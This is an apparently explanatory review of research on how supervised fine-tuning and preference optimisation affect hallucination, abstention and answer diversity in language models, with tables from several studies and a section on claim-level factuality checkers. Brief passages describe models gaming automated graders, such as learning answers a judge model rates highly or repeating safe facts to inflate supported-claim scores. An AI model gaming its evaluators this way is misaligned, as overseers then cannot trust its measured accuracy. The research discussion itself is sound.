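Goldberg pointed out that even a well-chosen reward cannot reinforce abstention if the model never abstains during training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 sampled answers. If an SFT model said "I don't know" once in a million answers, a run of that size would have a 77% chance of containing no examples. Goldberg suggested teaching some abstention with SFT and then refining it with reinforcement learning, but worried that models might abstain too often. DPO avoids the sampling problem because developers can write "I don't know" answers into the preference pairs.

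### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about SFT by varying how many facts in the fine-tuning data were new to the model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question from the pretrained model, using varied example questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right.

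They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0% after 5 to 10 passes over the data. It fell to 38.8% after 50 passes, when the model had memorised every example. Without the unknown facts, the extra passes barely reduced accuracy.

Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. On questions that the pretrained model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. In this experiment, accuracy fell as the model memorised the unknown facts, although Goldberg had considered memorisation harmless.

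Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear model to the results and found that learning unknown facts that made up a tenth of the dataset was associated with a drop of 0.8 percentage points on familiar types of question and 0.3 points on new types. They took the drop on new types as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

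How much this matters in practice depends on how long training lasts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and if training stopped at the best point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. The SFT model from which Ouyang and colleagues started PPO had made only two passes over its data. The experiment also used one model and one-line answers, whereas a single SFT biography can contain a dozen facts, both known and unknown.

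Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results at the best stopping point, as shares of all test questions.

| Training data | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the facts unknown, with true answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The same, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

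The new labels reduced wrong answers by 35 percentage points and right answers by 7. Under the scoring rule above, the second model scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also stayed at 61.8% through 50 passes.

Whether a model learns to abstain on unfamiliar questions depends on which fine-tuning examples are labelled "I don't know". Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 on trivia questions. The first was trained only on true answers and gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples and learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but assigned to random examples, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.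 Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a model answers an unfamiliar question with the kind of answer that was paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

These results weaken Goldberg's claim that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning. SFT can teach a model to abstain if developers first test what that model knows and write the examples to match. This is easy for one-line answers but laborious for biographies, where someone must remove the facts the model doesn't know and keep the rest. Examples written for one model may also be wrong for another. Goldberg made this point about developers who train small models on the answers of larger ones. The small model may learn to make up answers when only the larger one knows the facts, and to abstain on questions it could have answered.

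SFT on unfamiliar facts may also make answers more generic. *PRISM* (2026) summarises work by Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on weakly stored facts reduced its attention to the subject of a question. The model then gave plausible but generic answers even when it had the relevant knowledge. A model affected in this way might write a biography of Oelrich that describes a typical engineer of her time, even though its training data described the footbridge.

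### Learned guessing or damaged knowledge

Another possible explanation for Gekhman and colleagues' results is that learning new facts made the model lose ones it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this interference account against the behaviour-cloning account in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

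Invented places with realistic names did more harm than those with codes for names, although the model had to learn answers it could not have known in both cases. If learning such answers alone taught it to guess, the harm should have been similar. With a million invented places, realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while codes reduced it by at most 4 at any scale. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell more when the invented names were more like real ones, by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures, and 10.3 for realistic names.

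Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, which links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. When the model learns that new place $j$ is in country $a$, the score of that country as an answer for an old place $h$ changes roughly in proportion to

$$\eta \,\langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\langle k_j, k_h \rangle$ measures the overlap between the two places' representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" a likelier answer for Milan. A random code overlaps very little with Milan, so learning its country leaves the fact about Milan almost intact.

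The remedy that worked best was self-distillation, in which the model learns new examples while a penalty keeps its output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{earlier}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The earlier copy had trained for one pass on known facts only, so it had learned the question format without learning anything new. On real facts, half of them unknown, ordinary SFT reduced accuracy on known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation reduced it by about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

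Self-distillation also helped when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation. An AI judge rated the self-distilled model's answers slightly higher.

These experiments explain only some of the errors that the behaviour-cloning argument covers. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Goldberg was mostly concerned with questions that the model could never answer, such as the birth year of someone it has barely read about, where it has no stored fact to lose. The result with codes also does not rule out learned guessing, because the model may have learned to guess about codes but not about ordinary names.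 Kang and colleagues tested unfamiliar questions directly and found that the answers followed the fine-tuning examples. Interference could therefore explain the loss of known facts, and imitation the confident guesses about unknown ones.

Self-distillation is also a problem for the strong form of this view, because it shows that developers can repair some of the harm from SFT by changing SFT itself. It uses a KL penalty much like the one in RLHF, but needs no judge, reward or comparison of answers.

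### Rewards that penalise false claims

Preference optimisation has most to offer on long answers, because it can score a biography without anyone rewriting it. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on biographies and then ran PPO from that checkpoint, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. Checking every claim against Wikipedia during training would have been too slow, so they trained reward models to predict the score.

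The reward model had the same weakness as an SFT model. Kang and colleagues trained one version on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which contained true facts that Llama 2 lacked. This version learned to give high scores to claims it could not assess. They trained a second, "conservative" version on biographies written by Llama 2. Claims beyond Llama 2's knowledge were mostly false there, so this version learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

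| Share of claims that were true | SFT | PPO with the ordinary reward model | PPO with the conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward made about as many true claims as the SFT model, or more, and far fewer false ones. Its answers became less specific on unfamiliar subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the PPO model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets. A reward that penalises false claims can therefore make answers vaguer, which is sensible when the model lacks the details but gives the reader less information.

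Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, obtained a larger improvement with DPO. They had a language model write ten biographies of each of 288 well-known people, then used software to split each biography into claims and check them against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer. Their method, FactTune-FS, ran SFT on all the biographies and then DPO on the pairs. Instead of checking claims against Wikipedia, a second version, FactTune-MC, turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a pretrained model and treated the claim as more likely to be true if the answers agreed.

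The table shows the average number of correct and false claims per answer for models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own RLHF model.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| FactTune-FS | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
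| FactTune-MC | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

FactTune-FS made fewer than half as many false claims in biographies as the SFT model and over 40% more correct ones. Tian and colleagues report a 53% reduction in the error rate relative to Llama-2-Chat, though their detailed results show a 47% reduction in the share of false claims and a 56% reduction in their number. Some of the gain may reflect what the checker tends to accept, because the same software supplied the training labels and the main test scores. GPT-4 judged FactTune-FS more fluent than the SFT model in only 33 of 100 comparisons.

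The FactTune-MC results support an assumption behind the whole argument, that a model's own uncertainty is some guide to whether its claims are true. For the original Llama at the same size, FactTune-MC measured confidence using answers from the pretrained version of the model being trained, without any outside source of truth. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 70% to 82%. False claims fell from 6.5 to 2.4 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 13.5 to 9.7.

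Preference optimisation can also weaken this signal. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning. The correction depends on this link between confidence and accuracy, and training a model to sound sure may weaken it.

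When a preferred biography contains false sentences, ordinary DPO reinforces them along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses finer labels to reduce the influence of hallucinated content, and reports a score of 77.5% on its main factuality test, against 56.8% for Tian and colleagues' method. The lead was much smaller on the Wikipedia-based measure that Tian and colleagues used, at 25.6% against 22.7%.

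### What ordinary preferences reward

Kang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues built their rewards to penalise false claims. With ordinary preference data, nobody sets the cost of a mistake in advance. The judges' choices set it instead. If $r_R$, $r_I$ and $r_W$ are the rewards for a right answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer, then guessing pays when

$$p > \frac{r_I - r_W}{r_R - r_W}$$

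provided that right answers earn more than wrong ones.

Suppose judges prefer Oelrich's correct birth year to "I don't know" in 88% of comparisons, and "I don't know" to a wrong year in 62%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gaps are 2 and 0.5, so the threshold for guessing is 0.5/2.5, or 20%. A model trained on these preferences should guess whenever it is more than 20% sure, even though the judges ranked all three answers sensibly. If judges fail to notice wrong years and prefer any definite year to "I don't know", $r_W$ is higher than $r_I$. The threshold is then negative, and the model should always guess.

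Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such preferences in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They started with a public dataset of comparisons by people and AI judges and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. When the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. Their method, F-DPO, also changes the loss so that training keeps pushing factual and hallucinated answers apart until the factual one leads by a wide margin.

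They ran ordinary DPO and F-DPO on seven instruction-tuned models. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
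| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, as the pessimistic view would predict. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, though Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training. The paper's best-known result, the fall from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B, is less typical because ordinary DPO also reduced that model's rate, by 12 points.

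The cleanest test of whether the preferences were at fault is to swap the mislabelled pairs and leave the DPO loss unchanged. Chaduvula and colleagues did this with five of the models, and all five hallucinated less than with ordinary DPO. Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate fell from 23.8% to 17.6%, slightly below its starting rate. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that it rates highly, although its scores correlated well with people's ratings on a sample (0.8).

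The starting models were finished assistants, so the table does not compare DPO with the SFT stage before it. Chaduvula and colleagues came closer to that comparison when they tested versions of Qwen2.5-14B on 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, without using GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. The original assistant got 50.0% right. Additional SFT reduced this to 37.1%, and SFT on factually correct answers alone still reduced it to 39.3%. Running ordinary DPO after the factual SFT raised the score to 45.2%, and running F-DPO raised it to 56.1%.

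On this test, SFT did more harm than ordinary DPO, even when the SFT examples were true, and DPO recovered some of the loss. Ordinary DPO's recovery was about 30 questions on one model, so it is modest evidence. F-DPO gained a further 11 points, which is stronger evidence that preference optimisation corrects false answers best when its labels account for truth.

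## The view that data and reward matter more than the training method

A third group of researchers doubts that RLHF versus SFT is the right comparison. Part of their case rests on a model whose repetitive answers researchers attributed to the wrong training method.

### What OpenAI did to text-davinci-002

OpenAI offered text-davinci-002 to customers in 2022. On some prompts, the model put far more probability on one specific answer than did davinci, the original GPT-3 model. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post by a researcher writing as janus, documented the behaviour. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

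Janus later heard from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Assuming RLHF had seemed safe because reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, and because janus had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

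In a footnote to its January 2022 InstructGPT announcement, OpenAI wrote that the models it sold used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". It later described that method in an index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI called this FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". It trained the next model, text-davinci-003, using PPO with a reward model.

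FeedME uses the SFT loss, but human preferences still enter through the choice of examples. If earlier models write answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, and labellers give it the top mark with probability $a(y)$, the model-written part of the training data follows

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, q(y)\, a(y)$$

This has the same form as the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with $a(y)$ in place of $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose an earlier model writes a specific biography of Oelrich 70% of the time and a generic one 30% of the time, and labellers give top marks to 10% of the specific ones and 20% of the generic ones. The generic biography's share of the data rises to 46%. If developers train on that data, then sample and filter again, the generic share reaches 77% by the third round.

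OpenAI may have done something like this. Jan Leike, a co-author of the InstructGPT announcement, said that the rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models". A commenter on the correction pointed out that if those models had gone through RLHF and already repeated themselves, SFT would only have copied repetition that RLHF had caused. OpenAI did not say how it had trained the earlier models.

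The comparison with davinci had another weakness. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces text-davinci-002 to code-davinci-002, a model trained on text and billions of lines of code. The two models janus compared therefore differed in their pretraining as well as their fine-tuning.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and found that some RLHF models had higher entropy than their base models. These early experiments suggest that a model can become repetitive without reinforcement learning. That was also janus's conclusion, though janus still believed that RLHF can have the same effect. Nobody outside OpenAI could investigate much further, because the company had not published the training data.

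### Two lines of training from one base model

The training data for Olmo 3 are public. Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. The Think and Instruct lines both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that pass an automatic check. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

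The SFT data differ greatly. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers with reasoning, generated by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct learned from about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, with more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 15 sets of prompts, most with 500 prompts each, covering summaries, code, mathematics, general instructions, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning before comparing the final answers.

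Their main measure uses embeddings. A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers, $e_i$, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For $K$ answers, diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

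They also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers the sample effectively contains. It takes the table of all pairwise cosines, divides it by $K$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (numbers that show how far the answers spread along independent directions) and computes

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all 16 answers are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common.

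The same $D$ can occur with different Vendi scores. If 15 biographies of Oelrich are identical and one is wholly unrelated, $D$ is 0.125 and the Vendi score is 1.3. If all 16 differ slightly, with a cosine of 0.875 for every pair, $D$ is again 0.125 but the Vendi score is 2.0. The finished Think model averaged a $D$ of 0.12 and a Vendi score of about 1.8, closer to the second case. An "effective number" near two can therefore reflect many slightly different replies rather than two distinct ones.

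The next table shows how embedding diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT looks responsible for the loss of diversity, while in the Instruct line DPO looks much more harmful. Karouzos and colleagues explain the contrast by how much diversity remained before DPO. They argue that Think's answers were already so alike after SFT that the better and worse answers in its DPO pairs would both have been typical for the model, leaving DPO little difference to train on. Think's smaller loss cannot be due only to its having less diversity to lose, because DPO removed about 37% of the diversity that Instruct still had and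 only about 11% of Think's.

The clearest sign that data matter, though easy to miss in these averages, is that SFT with the same kind of training loss reduced diversity on one set of examples and increased it on another. Instruct's SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint, so its 38% loss of diversity combines two rounds of supervised training. The first removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second, on broader data, restored 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a model that had little diversity left.

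They also describe Think's larger SFT loss as uniform across the tasks, but their detailed results show it on 13 of the 15. The exceptions are IFEval, which tests precise formatting instructions, and WildBench, a collection of real users' requests.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table gives the embedding diversity itself for five of them.

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Think after DPO | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO |
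|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Instruct's large average loss of diversity at DPO comes mostly from summaries, TruthfulQA and some of the code and mathematics tasks. On the four sets closest to ordinary chat (Alpaca, WritingPrompts, WildBench and PRISM, which covers contested values), SFT removed an average of 56% of the base model's diversity and DPO a further 10%. SFT caused most of the loss on those prompts in both model lines. On school mathematics, DPO made Instruct's answers more varied.

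More varied wording can hide that responses have become more alike in meaning. On story prompts, a length-adjusted measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while embedding diversity, which measures differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering caused the Think models' low diversity by making them skip the reasoning. Diversity stayed low on most tasks, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. Their detailed results for summaries fit that conclusion less well. On the TL;DR dataset, diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But summary quality fell sharply without the reasoning, so at least some of the added diversity may be among poor summaries.

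### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A model that stops making mistakes will usually also give less varied answers, which is not a fault. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones. If training lowered the first figure from 0.40 to 0.20 and the second from 0.30 to 0.15, for example, the drop among correct answers would be 0.15, or three quarters of the total drop of 0.20. Three quarters of the narrowing would then be genuine, and the rest would come from removing errors.

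On IFEval, 83% of the drop in diversity was genuine by this measure. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems (MBPP) and below 10% for another (HumanEval). Diversity loss can therefore be harmful on some tasks and a form of quality control on others.

None of the six tasks resembles writing a biography or a story, where no checker can separate good answers from bad ones. AI judges preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of distinct stories per prompt had fallen from 6.9 to about 2.6. A reader who wants one good story gains more from this change than a reader who wants ten.

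Narrowing also affects the accuracy of majority voting, which samples a model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, majority voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think was already right 93% of the time and its 16 answers were nearly the same. On TruthfulQA, it made every model less accurate. The models had settled on the misconception that the question was designed to test, so repeated sampling produced the same false answer.

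### How much the Olmo comparison can prove

Because the two lines share an SFT checkpoint, their similar final levels (34% and 38%) might reflect that checkpoint and not a common effect of the training recipe. A separate SFT run from the base model on Instruct's data would have removed this doubt.

The training data was not randomly assigned either. Think's examples came from fewer teacher models than Instruct's, but they also contained long reasoning and covered a different mix of tasks, and the DPO pairs differed too. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the small number of teachers is the cause, but their comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences. Their advice to draw SFT answers from many models is a reasonable inference, but they have not tested it.

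RL-Zero's 93% is also weak evidence about training on human preferences, because most of its variants earned rewards for mathematics, code or following format instructions. It also improved the base model less in ways that users would want. Its variants solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 80% for Instruct, and judges rated their stories no better than the base model's. RL-Zero does show that changing the reward makes a difference under a single algorithm. A variant rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while one rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%.

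All of these figures describe variety within a prompt, so they do not show that either line's individual answers became less specific.

### Different preference methods on the same data

Another test of the view is to hold the preference data fixed and change the algorithm. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) did this with the original 7-billion-parameter Llama in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained one SFT model on instructions and then applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to it separately. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. ORPO adds a contrast between preferred and rejected answers to the ordinary SFT loss and drops the penalty for drifting from a reference model. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which leaves the SFT model unchanged and picks the one of its 16 answers that the reward model scores highest.

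A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. On prompts like those in training, the methods scored about the same. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost on two other sets of instructions, at a temperature of 1. A negative number means the method did better on that set.

| Method | Loss on AlpacaEval | Loss on multi-step instructions |
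|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | −1.8 |
| PPO | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 10.3 | −8.5 |
| KTO | 12.8 | −6.1 |
| ORPO | 15.5 | −3.4 |
| Best of 16 | 13.0 | −7.3 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO best maintained their factual accuracy on new prompts and that SFT did worst. Their results support the conclusion about DPO and KTO, but PPO lost more accuracy than SFT on both of these sets. PPO and best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model but scored several points apart, which counts against the view that the choice of algorithm hardly matters.

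The methods differed less in diversity, and an average of three measures barely separated them. On the embedding measure alone, responses were less varied after every preference method than after SFT, except for ORPO, the only one whose loss includes SFT. Kirk and colleagues had found an effect in the same direction for RLHF.

Answer length depended on both the method and the data. DPO and KTO often gave wordier answers than SFT, while PPO gave more concise ones. Yet an earlier PPO model, which the dataset's developers had trained on the same kind of instructions, had become long-winded. Janiak and colleagues had added safety examples to their preference data, and they suggest that these weakened the tendency towards longer answers.

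The SFT baseline in these comparisons was not trained on the safety examples, so its gap with the other models reflects both new data and new methods. Learning rates and values of $\beta$ also differed between methods, so PPO might have ranked differently with other settings. People agreed with the AI judge on accuracy in 78% of cases. The judge's definition of accuracy included completeness, which could favour DPO's long answers.

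Experiments that keep the algorithm the same and change the reward support the data-and-reward view better, at least for accuracy. Kang and colleagues made PPO more accurate by changing the reward model's training data, and Chaduvula and colleagues improved DPO by swapping mislabelled pairs. Neither change required a new training method, but the tests in both studies differ too much from Janiak and colleagues' for a direct comparison.

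### The reply from those who blame the method

Those who blame preference optimisation can accept all of this and still object that two methods may amplify the same slight preference in the data by very different amounts. Suppose an SFT model writes the specific and the generic biography of Oelrich equally often, and judges prefer the generic one in 62% of comparisons. If developers continue SFT on the winning answers, 62% of the examples are generic, and a model that imitates them perfectly will write the generic biography 62% of the time.

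With RLHF, the same judgements amount to a reward gap of 0.5, as in the earlier example. At $\beta = 1$, the exact solution gives the generic biography a 62% share, the same as with SFT. At $\beta = 0.1$, the share is 99%. SFT reproduces the proportions in its data, whereas preference optimisation with a small $\beta$ goes well beyond them. GX-Chen and colleagues identified this small-$\beta$ condition, and the data alone do not account for its effect.

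The Instruct line looks like an example of this on news summaries, where diversity fell from 0.28 to 0.08 at DPO, and on TruthfulQA, where it halved. Karouzos and colleagues accept much of the objection, concluding that data determine when and how abruptly a model loses variety, but that raising the final level probably requires changing the training objective.

The objection is less able to explain where most of the diversity is lost. SFT stops at the proportions in its data, but if two teachers wrote all the answers, the data already has little variety. Repeated filtering, as in the FeedME example, can also push a supervised model beyond its original proportions. Amplification by itself would not predict the rise in Instruct's diversity on school mathematics after DPO.

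A crossed experiment could measure the effects of both the data and the training method. Researchers would run SFT twice on one base model with the same prompts, once using answers from a single teacher and once using answers from many. They would continue training each checkpoint in two ways, with DPO at several values of $\beta$ and with further SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs. If the choice of teachers changed the final answers more than the choice between DPO and further SFT did, the data would be the main cause. The training objective would be the main cause if models from both checkpoints gave equally narrow answers after DPO with a small $\beta$ but still gave varied answers after further SFT.

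## How false claims are counted when two models are compared

To measure accuracy as well as variety, such an experiment would need a way to count false claims. For long answers, researchers mostly use software that splits each answer into claims, looks for evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. These tools differ at almost every step. Even when their labels are right, two ways of summarising the same counts can rank the models in opposite orders.

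### From an answer to labelled claims

Suppose a model writes, "Marta Oelrich was a gifted engineer who was born in Riga in 1886 and designed a footbridge in Cēsis." Only the birth year is wrong, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would lose information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The paper therefore scored atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. This sentence contains about six: Oelrich was an engineer, she was gifted, she was born in Riga, she was born in 1886, she designed a footbridge, and the footbridge is in Cēsis.

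FActScore checks such facts against Wikipedia. A later tool, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses Google instead. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses Google but is designed for answers that mix facts with opinions or advice.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | Splits each sentence into atomic facts | Does the same, then rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone | Takes claims from each sentence, using the sentences around it as context |
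| Drop some claims | Keeps everything | Drops facts that seem irrelevant to the question | Drops opinions, advice, fiction and anything else that nobody could check |
| Find evidence | Passages from the person's Wikipedia page | Google results, from five searches per fact | Google results, from one search per claim |
| Label each claim | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported or not |
| Combine the labels | Share of facts with support, ignoring answers that abstain | F1@K, which also rewards detail | F1@K |

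The claim that Oelrich was gifted shows why the second step matters. No source could settle it, so VeriScore would drop it, while FActScore would keep it and probably label it unsupported. If preference optimisation leads a model to add more praise or advice, its FActScore could fall even though it made no new false statements. In Song and colleagues' tests, VeriScore's extractor found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in stories. Human raters preferred its lists of claims 93% of the time when comparing them with SAFE's, although the researchers ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money.

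Extraction also introduces errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, had people inspect 451 facts from SAFE's extractor and found that 12.7% were incomplete. About half of these were missing a condition. In one case, the original answer predicted that gold could lose 20–50% of its price if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extractor left out the condition. VeriFact uses three language models to look for such gaps and then repairs them.

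Repeated claims matter most when two answers differ in length. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, found that extractors working on one sentence at a time list a fact again whenever the answer restates it, for example in an introduction and a summary. This happens more often in longer answers. A model can therefore raise its share of supported claims by repeating its safest facts. FaStfact reduces this repetition by extracting claims from several sentences at once.

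All three tools count an unsupported claim as an error, even though it may be true. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Obscure people such as Oelrich are a particular problem because little evidence about them exists. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for evidence on 30 claims about little-known people, none of which Wikipedia supported, and found support for three.

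Some later tools search more thoroughly for evidence. FaStfact reads whole web pages instead of the short extracts that Google displays. BAFE, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia does not support.

Other changes were mainly meant to save time and money. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to extract and label all of an answer's claims in one pass. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 for whole models but only 0.80 for individual answers, so it is better suited to comparing models' average accuracy than to comparing two answers. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to group related claims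 and search only when its confidence was low. It needed about three searches per answer, while SAFE needed 107.

### Agreement with human checkers

Zhao and colleagues compared three tools on 786 biographical facts that three people had checked with full internet access. FActScore agreed with the majority of the human checkers on 70% of the facts, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%. Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's lower agreement mainly to its reliance on a single Wikipedia page.

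Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2 percentage points for FActScore. This error is the difference between the checker's overall score for a model and the score people gave it, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out. The reported figure also uses whichever version of the checker worked best for each model. The version that worked best for InstructGPT was off by 1.4 points on that model, but by 9.9 points on Perplexity AI, an assistant that searches the web.

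A checker distorts the comparison between two models if its errors differ in size or direction between them. Perplexity AI was 29 points more accurate than InstructGPT according to the human labels, but only 20.5 points more accurate according to this version of the checker. The distortion should be smaller for an SFT model and its preference-optimised successor, which probably write more alike than these two systems. Researchers can test for this distortion by having people check a sample of claims from each model.

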